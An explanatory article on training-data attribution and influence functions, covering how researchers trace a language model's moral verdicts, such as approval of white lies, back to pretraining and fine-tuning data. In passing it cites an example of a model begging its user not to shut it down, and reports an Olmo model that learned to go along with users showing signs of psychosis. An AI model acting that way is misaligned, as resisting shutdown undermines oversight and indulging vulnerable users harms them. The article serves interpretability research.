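# Training-data attribution and the sources of a language model's moral judgments

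## What it means to trace a moral verdict to training data

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating which training examples produced a given model output. Researchers have mostly used it to find mislabeled examples and understand odd behavior, and a few have recently applied it to moral questions. Suppose someone asks a language model whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and the model answers that it is not. That answer is a moral verdict, and something in the model's training presumably accounts for it. Candidates include advice columns, novels in which kind characters tell such lies, an ethics lecture on a university website, and a paid rater who preferred the gentler of two replies. Can anyone find out which of these was responsible? If so, would that show whether the verdict responds to moral reasons, or only where the model picked it up?

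### The stages of training and what each leaves behind

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer uses a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, to adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody labels anything in the corpus as right or wrong for the model, but the corpus is full of people judging each other, and a model that predicts such text well has to learn which verdicts tend to follow which descriptions. The possible sources of a moral verdict from this stage are the documents in the corpus.

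In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers collect prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those responses. A source at this stage could be one demonstration answer about white lies, or thousands of demonstrations that never mention lying but share a considerate tone.

Preference training works on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or a model judges one of the two better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. This preference label usually doesn't include a reason. A rater who chose the reply that was more lenient about white lies may have agreed with it or liked that it was shorter. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a program or another model scores them, so the record consists of prompts, attempts and scores.

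These stages differ greatly in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining used about 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Post-training, which is all the training done after the base model was finished, used 1.7 million documents and 1.6 billion tokens, or roughly one token in 2,900.

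The small stages of training can still matter. *Where do LLM values come from*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, followed a later model in the same family, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its training. After each stage, the researchers gave the model 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two values, and ranked 265 values by how strongly the replies favored them. The largest shifts came in supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the smallest in reinforcement learning. However, the researchers did not ask for verdicts on acts, and in many models the value rankings correlated with a general readiness to refuse requests. The result is therefore a fairly coarse hint about where to look for the source of a moral verdict.

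Some developers also write down the values they are aiming for. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith observe that many humans think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but they want Claude not to tell even white lies like this. Their honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions and leave open what Claude should think of a person who fibs about a gift. A model could therefore follow the document perfectly and still answer "not wrong" to the question about the friend. If it answered "wrong", training on a rule about its own speech might have affected its judgment of other people, since the same document reports that training on quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. Attribution is supposed to settle whether this happened.

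### How a verdict becomes a number

Attribution needs something to attribute, which researchers call the query: the particular output whose origin they want. A sentence of free text is awkward for this purpose, so they work with the probabilities that the model assigns to rival answers. For a question $q$, a simple verdict score is

$$v(q) = \log P(\text{wrong} \mid q) - \log P(\text{not wrong} \mid q).$$

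Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.20 and "not wrong" 0.60, with the remaining 0.20 spread over continuations such as "it depends". The score is then $\log(0.20/0.60)$, about −1.10 in natural logarithms. A score of zero would mean the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score would mean "wrong" is more likely. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

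Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, uses a score of this kind with the sign reversed, and pools "Acceptable" with "Yes" and "Unacceptable" with "No". Logarithms are useful here because many of the probabilities are small. In Shi's data, 59 percent of the benchmark items had a probability of "Acceptable" below 0.1. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 is negligible on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale it counts as much as any other doubling.

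The score inherits every quirk of the prompt. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) built its moral score from two sorts of prompt, one stating that a practice in some country is ethical or unjustifiable, the other stating that people in that country believe it is. The second sort asks for a report of opinion, and a model could get it right without any leaning of its own. Even innocent rewording can move the probabilities. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) therefore introduced a measure that averages over ways of asking. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) writes it, for an answer $a$ and a set $Z$ of equivalent question forms, as

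$$P(a \mid Z(q)) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} P(a \mid z(q)).$$

Averaging leaves at least two problems unsolved. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier findings that first-token probabilities can differ substantially from the answers a model goes on to write. A score that compares only two answers also leaves out the probability of any other reply. This matters for the white lie, because "it depends" is a sensible answer.

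The verdict score also differs from accuracy on a moral benchmark, which is the share of items where the model's answer matches a label chosen by the benchmark's makers. Accuracy requires a correct answer, but people disagree about questions such as whether white lies are wrong. Accuracy also changes only when an answer flips, so the verdict score can shift substantially with little change in accuracy. In Shi's experiments, adding a fixed vector to the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B shifted the score on rule-framed questions by an average of 2.0 to 2.9 units, while overall accuracy rose only from 61.3 to 65.0 percent. Accuracy is therefore unsuitable for methods that estimate the effect of a tiny change in the parameters, because they need a quantity that changes smoothly.

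The score also doesn't measure the reasons a model gives for its verdict. A model might explain that kindness outweighs candor in small matters, but that explanation is a separate output with its own sources, and it may have little to do with the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that, regardless of size or prompt, they overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, which appeals to universal principles. In some models, the stated justification didn't match the action they chose. For such a model, tracing the explanation to training data wouldn't identify the sources of the verdict.

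### What it would be for a verdict to track reasons

A judgment tracks reasons if it depends on the features that make an act right or wrong, so that it would change if they did. Reason-tracking is therefore a pattern across cases, and no single answer can establish it. In the example of the friend, she might ask about a scarf she has already bought, or about a business plan that is about to use up her savings. Flattery would do her little harm in the first case and a great deal in the second, so a verdict that tracks reasons should move toward "wrong" from the first to the second. It should stay the same when only her name or the order of the answer options changes.

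The idea is similar to the distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons), which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Haas and colleagues. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate the outward form of moral reasoning without any stable basis for it, which they call the facsimile problem. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) break competence into parts that a test can score, including spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing when information is missing.

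There is good evidence that current models can name the considerations that matter in a moral case. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote scoring guides for moral analyses of cases, and their guides included 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written ones. This doesn't show that the models' verdicts depend on those considerations, and sensitivity to wording can easily be mistaken for sensitivity to moral considerations. Shi trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a moral question appealed to a rule or to consequences. The classifier was always right on questions built from familiar templates, but on 32 freshly worded items it was right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a hand-made keyword detector. Shi therefore claims only that the model distinguishes two ways of asking a moral question,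 not that it reasons in two ways.

### Three senses of "source"

The question "Where did the model get that?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from presenting an answer to one as an answer to another.

Tracing a moral verdict to training data can mean finding text that matches it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution. A source counts if it contains the output word for word, paraphrases it, or logically implies it. If a model says that it is fine to praise a friend's dreadful haircut, a blog post saying the same would count. But the list of matching texts depends only on the output, not on the model that produced it. A second model that gave the same answer would get the same list, even if it had not been trained on any of those texts. For this reason,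 Liu and colleagues, whose system searches training data for exact matches, warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes.

It can instead be a request for contributing data, meaning data whose removal would change the answer. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution. Write $D$ for the training data and $s$ for some part of it. The contribution of $s$ to the verdict score is

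$$\Delta_s(q) = v_{D}(q) - v_{D \setminus s}(q),$$

the score of the actual model minus the score of a model that had the same training without $s$. When $s$ is a single example, this is its leave-one-out effect. Suppose that retraining without a batch of advice columns gave "wrong" a probability of 0.25 and "not wrong" 0.55. The score would go from −1.10 to −0.79, so the columns contributed −0.31, a push toward "not wrong". The user would still read "not wrong" either way. Worledge and colleagues separate these two standards, a change in the model's numerical error and a change in what the output means, and note that existing methods implement the numerical one. A document can thus count as an influence on a verdict without having decided it.

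Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much compute, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). Researchers instead use approximations, mainly influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. These approximations show that text can influence an output without matching it. In tests on factual questions, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that passages stating the fact changed the model's probability much less than the passages its method ranked as most influential.

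Most people who ask about a moral verdict probably want a third thing, an explanatory source: data that accounts for the model answering this way across cases, including the scarf, the haircut and the burnt dinner. *Where do LLM values come from* shows how a high score can fail to identify one. After preference training, an Olmo model had begun to go along with users who showed signs of psychosis. The researchers scored every preference pair for its influence on this behavior. The top pair rewarded compliance over refusal, but the bottom pair rewarded refusal. The scores did not show why the model learned from one and not the other, and some pair has to rank first for any behavior. When the same researchers tried to predict a model's value changes from whole datasets, a 1 percent sample did about as well as the full set, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread thinly across the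 data and so cannot be traced to a single document.

Searching a corpus for similar passages finds matching text. Researchers use influence functions and retraining experiments to look for contributing data. Attempts to find an explanatory source are newer and fewer. They involve scoring or removing whole groups of documents, or comparing what entire datasets encourage.

### Why the history of a verdict is worth having

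A person's view that white lies are harmless may come from parents, temperament and evolution, but nobody recorded those influences, and nobody can raise the same person again without one of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the human moral sense as a product of evolution and notes that philosophers still dispute whether it tracks anything real. On its account, models can acquire human values through the regularities in human text and through deliberate training. Both routes leave files, so in principle a developer can list everything that went into a model, remove something, retrain the model and see whether the verdict changes. This would bring a new kind of evidence to the old argument over whether a belief's origin can debunk or vindicate it. These methods need the training data itself, so independent work relies on fully open models such as Olmo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and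 colleagues, 2025) released the latest major version with the data and intermediate checkpoints from every stage.

Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from such a record. Those who build influence methods hold that these methods can trace documents behind an answer, even in large models. Critics reply that the scores do not identify causes and that different methods may disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they already wanted to make. More cautious researchers trust attribution only for groups of data, and only after an experimenter has intervened on the group and seen the verdict change.

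Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of a moral verdict affects its justification. Some think it doesn't, because good reasons to spare the friend's feelings are good reasons wherever the model learned them. Others think it does under specific conditions, for instance when the process behind the verdict would have produced it whether or not it was true.

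## The case for tracing answers to documents with influence functions

A trained model's parameters come from its training data, so we can explain its answer by tracing it through the parameters to the data. Koh and Liang (2017) built their method on this point in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Most earlier work on explaining neural networks treated the trained model as fixed and studied how changing the input changed its predictions. Koh and Liang wanted to estimate a training example's leave-one-out effect, which is how much a prediction would change if the model were retrained without that example.

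*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that begs its user not to shut it down. The model might be splicing together passages from its training text, or it might be drawing on something more general that it learned, and the reply alone doesn't show which. A list of the training sequences that most influenced the reply would help distinguish the two. According to Anthropic, near-identical passages at the top of the list would point to splicing, while passages related only by theme would suggest that the model had acquired more abstract concepts. Similarly, a model that approves of white lies might be repeating a line from etiquette guides, or it might have generalized from many stories about tactful people.

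### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions are much older than deep learning. Statisticians in the 1970s wanted to know how far a single odd data point could distort an estimate, and Grosse and colleagues trace the influence function to Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics. Koh and Liang also point to Cook's regression diagnostics and to Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" of 1972. The early applications were tiny, and one by Cook and Weisberg had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

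The derivation starts from training as a search for a minimum. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a number for how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on a training example $z$. For a language model, the loss on a document is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the document's tokens. With $n$ training examples, the trained parameters are the ones with the lowest average loss:

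$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Write $J(\theta)$ for this average loss, and give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\hat{\theta}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ amounts to removing $z$, because it cancels the weight $z$ already had.

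At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Nobody has an explicit formula for $\hat{\theta}(\epsilon)$ in a realistic model, but this equation is enough to find its rate of change. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

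$$H \frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat{\theta}) = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat{\theta}),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for the rate of change gives

$$\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat{\theta}).$$

This describes how the parameters move, which is of little interest by itself when there are billions of them. The last step is to choose a quantity $f(\theta)$ that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the verdict score $v(q)$, and apply the chain rule:

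$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat{\theta}).$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $f$. The predicted effect of removing $z$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat{\theta})$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ grows fastest, and the minus sign at the front reverses it, because extra weight on $z$ makes the model fit $z$ better. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ adjusts the resulting shift in parameters for the rest of the data. The shift is small where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would greatly increase the loss on other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The product with $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the shift in parameters into a change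 in the query. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the two multiply to a single number.

With $f = v(q)$, a positive influence means that more weight on the document moves the model toward "wrong", and removing it would move the model toward "not wrong". Dividing the influence by $n$ gives an estimate of the document's leave-one-out effect, with the same sign as the contribution $\Delta_s(q)$. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so a helpful training example has a negative score, because more weight on it lowers the loss. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) flip the sign so that a positive score marks an example that supported the output. Comparing lists of influential documents from two papers therefore requires checking each paper's convention.

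The influence-function formula is appealing mostly because it requires little computation. A researcher can combine the query's gradient with the inverse Hessian once, and then needs only one gradient and one multiplication per training example. For large models, even the Hessian is infeasible to compute, so researchers approximate it.

### Four labels on a white lie

A model with one parameter is enough to show every step. Suppose four people judge the white lie. Three answer "not wrong", recorded as 1, and one answers "wrong", recorded as 0. The model is a single number $\theta$, the estimated probability of the answer "not wrong", and its loss on a label $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the labels, so $\hat{\theta} = 0.75$.

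What happens without the dissenting label? Its gradient is $\hat{\theta} - y = 0.75$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every label, so $H = 1$ and the rate of change $d\hat{\theta}/d\epsilon$ is $-0.75$. Removal corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/4$, which gives

$$\hat{\theta}_{-z} - \hat{\theta} \approx -\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-0.75) = 0.1875.$$

The predicted estimate is therefore 0.9375. Exact retraining is easy here, because the mean of 1, 1 and 1 is 1, so the true rise is 0.25. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the rise by a quarter of the true change.

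The shortfall comes from treating a curve as a straight line. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the dissenting label, the minimum is at exactly $\hat{\theta}(\epsilon) = 0.75/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon = 0$, which no longer matches the curve at $\epsilon = -1/4$, where the label is removed. Equivalently, the formula accounts for the removed label's gradient but not for its share of the Hessian. Removing that share lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.75, and dividing the formula's estimate of 0.1875 by 0.75 gives the exact change, 0.25. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction at one stage and then drops it because it is negligible when $\epsilon$ is small.

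The error is negligible for a single document in a large corpus. With 400 labels in the same proportions, the predicted effect of removing one dissenting label is 0.001875, and the exact effect is about 0.001880. But the error is large again when a whole group is removed. The scores of all 100 dissenting labels add up to a predicted rise of 0.1875, while the true rise is 0.25, as in the smaller example. Koh and Liang left the effect of removing whole subpopulations as an open question, because the method depends on the model not changing too much.

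The choice of $f$ can make the error much worse. If $\theta$ is the probability of "not wrong" and $f$ is the verdict score $\log((1-\theta)/\theta)$, the score at $\hat{\theta} = 0.75$ is $\log(0.25/0.75)$, or about −1.10, and its slope is $-1/(0.75 \times 0.25)$, or about −5.33. The dissenting label's influence on the score is $-(-5.33) \times 0.75 = 4$, so the predicted effect of removing it is $-4/4 = -1$. The true effect is infinite, since the retrained model gives "wrong" a probability of zero. A language model's verdict score wouldn't change infinitely, but it can clearly change much more than the linear estimate when one side of a question has little support in the data.

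In the example, the most influential label is the one that the model's verdict contradicts. Each of the three "not wrong" labels has a gradient of −0.25 and an influence of about −1.33, and the four influences sum to zero because the gradients cancel at a minimum. Koh and Liang found the same tendency in a simple image classifier, where examples with a high training loss had more influence, so outliers could dominate. These scores correctly estimate the effect of deleting one label. But someone who asks why the model says "not wrong" presumably wants to know about the three people who gave that answer, and the scores make each of their labels look minor.

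### What a positive score would mean

The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- Training has reached a true minimum of the average loss. Otherwise the gradients do not cancel and the argument cannot start.
- The loss curves upward in every direction around that minimum. Otherwise $H$ may have no inverse, and there may be no single new minimum for the parameters to move to.
- The change in weight is small enough for the tangent to stay close to the curve.

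Large neural networks generally violate the first two, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, and critics doubt how much of the original interpretation survives.

If all three held, a positive score on $v(q)$ would mean that the model would have leaned slightly less toward "wrong" if it had trained without this document, with everything else the same. The score would give the size of the difference. The document would be a source in the contributive sense, and the researcher would have learned this without retraining the model.

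A document that pushes a model toward calling a white lie wrong may not condemn white lies, or even mention them. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, and some training images of a 7 made it less confident that a test image was a 7. Those training images were, to the model, very different from the test image. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of the formula, every 7 wrongly appeared helpful. An essay defending white lies could likewise push the verdict on a particular lie toward "wrong", for example by teaching the model to associate approval with a kind of case unlike this one.

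### Choosing the query

The usual query in work on language models is the probability of the output, here the log-probability of "not wrong". This is a poor choice for a moral verdict, because many documents make "not wrong" more likely without favoring it over "wrong".

The model from earlier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.20 and "not wrong" a probability of 0.60. Suppose that training on a collection of quizzes teaches it to pick one of the offered answers instead of writing "it depends", which raises the two probabilities to 0.22 and 0.66, and that training on an advice column alone would change them to 0.18 and 0.62. (Real documents have far smaller effects.) The quizzes add 0.095 to the log-probability of "not wrong" and the advice column adds 0.033, so the quizzes rank higher on that measure. The advice column ranks higher on the verdict score, which it changes by −0.14 while the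 quizzes leave it unchanged, and only this ranking bears on the moral question.

The verdict score works better because it is a difference, and the influence on a difference is the difference of the influences:

$$\mathcal{I}_{v}(z) = \mathcal{I}_{\log P(\text{wrong})}(z) - \mathcal{I}_{\log P(\text{not wrong})}(z).$$

Any effect that a document has equally on both answers cancels out. This works well for moral verdicts because the rival answers follow the same question, concern the same friend and the same lie, and share almost all their words, so most of what would otherwise make irrelevant documents look influential cancels too.

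Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, introduced this kind of contrast to find the training data behind factual errors in summaries. They point out that the contrast makes little difference when a model can give only two answers, since making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has many possible outputs, so making the right one more likely doesn't necessarily make the wrong one less likely. In one test they planted errors in the training data, for instance by changing "England" to "China" in 2,383 news summaries. Existing influence methods found the planted errors less reliably than a keyword search. The contrastive method found them almost perfectly, with an average precision of up to 0.93 across such tests. The method also included two other improvements, so the contrast doesn't account for the entire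 gain, though Ladhak and colleagues call it critical in practice.

Research on grammar offers a closer parallel to moral verdicts, because it measures a model's preference between two nearly identical sentences. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Their query used the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, not accuracy. They trained five small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly displayed it, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on new pairs always fell further than when they removed a matched random set, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon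 lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by a median of only 0.3.

This is good evidence that a contrastive query can pick out data that affects a particular preference. The evidence comes from models of about 67 million parameters and from tens of thousands of sentences at a time, so it doesn't validate the score of any single sentence.

The contrast is not always necessary. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contain a given construction, so they knew which data had taught it. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave much the same results as ranking by the contrast for facts and for two of their four constructions, but it was not enough for the other two, including reflexives like "himself". Nobody knows in advance whether a moral question needs the contrast, so using it is safer.

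Even with the contrast, the right documents may not rank highest. In the largest model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on general text, the target construction appeared in up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences for one construction, but in at most 30 percent for reflexives. Many of the other sentences were more loosely related, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". Anyone searching for the sources of a verdict on white lies should therefore expect to find texts about related matters, such as tact or broken promises, and should not dismiss them as noise.

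"Wrong" and "not wrong" also differ by the word "not", so a document full of negations could shift the balance between them for reasons unrelated to morality. Averaging over wordings can help here too, if the lenient answer has no negation in some of them, as with "acceptable" against "unacceptable". This requires no new mathematics, because the influence on an average is the average of the influences. The examples may also share an irrelevant theme. *Concept Influence* (2026) showed that queries based on the loss on test examples tend to retrieve training data about generic concepts in those examples, and that a query built around the trait itself finds the relevant data more directly.

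Any smooth function of the parameters can serve as the query, so a researcher can trace more than a single verdict. For example, the query could be the difference between the model's verdict scores for the friend's scarf and for her business plan. The influential documents would then be those that make the model treat the two cases differently. Treating them differently is closer to what reason-tracking requires than a verdict on either case.

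### The early demonstrations

Koh and Liang's experiments in 2017 gave the method its credibility in machine learning. They first tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retrained the classifier, and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They then tested a small neural network that had not finished converging, which violates the method's assumptions. The predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, although here they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

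They also tested whether influence functions could find a fault they had deliberately introduced into training data. From hospital records on about 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted to the hospital. A model trained on this data wrongly predicted readmission for many other children. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal why, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores did reveal the cause. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

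In another test, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss or choosing at random. They then compared two image classifiers that both recognized the same photograph of a fish. One had relied on training images with similar pixels, while the other had learned what a clownfish looks like, partly from a photograph of a dog. People hope to detect the same kind of difference behind a language model's moral verdicts.

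These results make a strong case for using influence functions on small models when the right answer is clear. In the hospital data, the model had 127 features, and Koh and Liang already knew that four records were the cause. A language model's judgment about white lies may depend on a great many documents, and there is no known answer to check the attribution against.

### Tracing undesirable answers

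Safety researchers hope to use the same method on undesirable behavior. If a model repeats a government's false version of a massacre, influence scores might show whether the cause was propaganda in the training data, euphemisms in news coverage, or a lack of data that led the model to fabricate an answer. Developers could then remove the responsible data or use unlearning to reduce its effect. Either fix might last longer than training the model to refuse.

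Most of this work is still only planned. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) qualitatively analyzes 70 prompts on one eight-billion-parameter model and traces its harmful answers to fine-tuning samples, not to documents in the pretraining corpus. Its results don't show whether propaganda in a corpus was responsible for a model's view of history.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models answer test questions from memory, using scientific papers known to be in the training data. When the questions were passages from those papers with words blanked out, the source papers ranked among the most influential training documents. When a language model had rewritten the same material as new problems, the source papers were much harder to find. Users' moral questions are usually more like the rewritten problems, because people describe situations from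 their own lives, so success at tracing copied text is weak evidence of how well the method would work on moral questions.

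## How tracing was scaled to large models and what it found

The hospital model that Koh and Liang debugged had 127 features, so a computer could calculate every term of the influence formula directly. In a model with billions of parameters, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of each training document take a huge amount of computation. Researchers have found shortcuts for both, but these affect what a score can show about a moral verdict.

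### The two costs

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down by using LiSSA, an iterative method that approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient through many small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of corrections, and the procedure starts again for every new query. According to Grosse and colleagues, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters before 2023.

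Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as one full pass of training. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, say this often costs more than $1 million for a language model. The document gradients don't depend on the query, so ideally a researcher would compute them once and store them. But each gradient is as large as the model, or 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The gradients for 365 million documents would fill almost 6 million terabytes.

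### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

Grosse and colleagues reduced the first cost with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique from research on faster training. They replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a close relative that never curves downward, and added a small constant called damping to the curvature in every direction. The result always has an inverse, even if the model hasn't finished training. EK-FAC then approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian in three steps:

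1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring any interaction between layers. This leaves one smaller block of the matrix per layer.
2. Split each block into two factors. The gradient for a layer's weights combines the layer's input $a$ with the gradient $g$ at its output. If $a$ and $g$ are statistically independent, the block is the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^{\top}$ and $S$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so the computer only has to invert the two factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries and each factor has a million.
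3. Correct the eigenvalues. The factors supply a set of directions, and the independence assumption implies a curvature for each one. EK-FAC replaces these implied curvatures with the average squared gradient measured along each direction.

A layer with one input and one output shows why the third step matters. If $a$ and $g$ are both 1 on half of the data and both 3 on the other half, the averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$ are both 5, so the second step gives a curvature of 25. The true value is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. The influence formula divides by the curvature, so using 25 instead of 41 would inflate the influence by 64 percent.

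Fitting the factors takes a lot of computation, but a researcher does it only once per model. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on a tiny language model, scoring 500 candidate documents per query. LiSSA took about 75 minutes per query, while EK-FAC took 70 minutes to set up and then less than four seconds per query. EK-FAC's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of a third method used as the reference, compared with 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for a method that ignored curvature. That is a good result for such a fast method, but at 0.61 EK-FAC and the reference still disagree a lot about which documents matter most.

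Like that test, the main check by Grosse and colleagues did not involve retraining without a document. They compared their estimates with a target they could compute, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model's parameters would change if one document were given slightly more weight, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on other data and for moving far from the current parameters. On five queries to an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched this target about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a method that ignored curvature. An EK-FAC score is therefore best read as an estimate of how the finished model would respond to a slight increase in a document's weight. Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the response function captures what happens in training.

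### Saving on document gradients

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to calculate gradients for fewer documents. Grosse and colleagues first tried choosing documents with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks them by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They then computed influence only for the 10,000 best matches. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called this unworkable because it missed documents related to the query at a more abstract level. For the question about white lies, such a filter would keep advice columns about lying to friends but probably discard a novel in which a guest praises a burnt dinner.

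The filter did help them decide how much unfiltered text to search. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million sequences would include ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten, and they searched at least 10 million. To make this search feasible, they kept compressed versions of many query gradients in memory and compared each document's gradient with all of them before discarding it. According to the talk, each batch held about 50 queries. Adding a query later meant computing the document gradients again.

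Projection makes it possible to keep the document gradients instead. A projection matrix $P$ shortens a gradient with billions of entries to a few thousand, and the influence becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx -(P\nabla_\theta f)^{\top}(PHP^{\top})^{-1}(P\nabla_\theta L(z)).$$

The shortened gradients fit on disk, so scoring a new query requires only one new gradient and a search through the stored ones.

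Choe and colleagues defend throwing away most of a gradient by arguing that damping already does something similar. Damping of size $\lambda$ multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$ by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$. A direction with ten times as much curvature as the damping keeps 91 percent of its contribution, while one with a tenth as much keeps 9 percent. Dropping the low-curvature directions therefore loses little. This is a good argument for a projection that keeps the high-curvature directions, but for their large models Choe and colleagues used a random projection, which doesn't select them. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that projection would work, because the inverse Hessian makes most directions about equally important.

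An ordinary projection matrix is also enormous, taking up 128 TB for 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions. LoGra, Choe and colleagues' method, avoids this by using the same structure as EK-FAC. It shortens a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and multiplies the short versions, so it never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices need only about 1 GB.

Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, and at the speed they report, one A100 (a data-center GPU) would need about 59 hours to produce them. Comparing these gradients with 256 queries was about 6,500 times as fast as using EK-FAC, which would have taken 11,300 GPU hours. The loss of accuracy seems small. On small models that they could retrain many times, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than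 the other methods. However, they could only assume that most of the web text was in Llama 3's training data, and a document can get a high score even if the model never saw it and so couldn't have learned from it.

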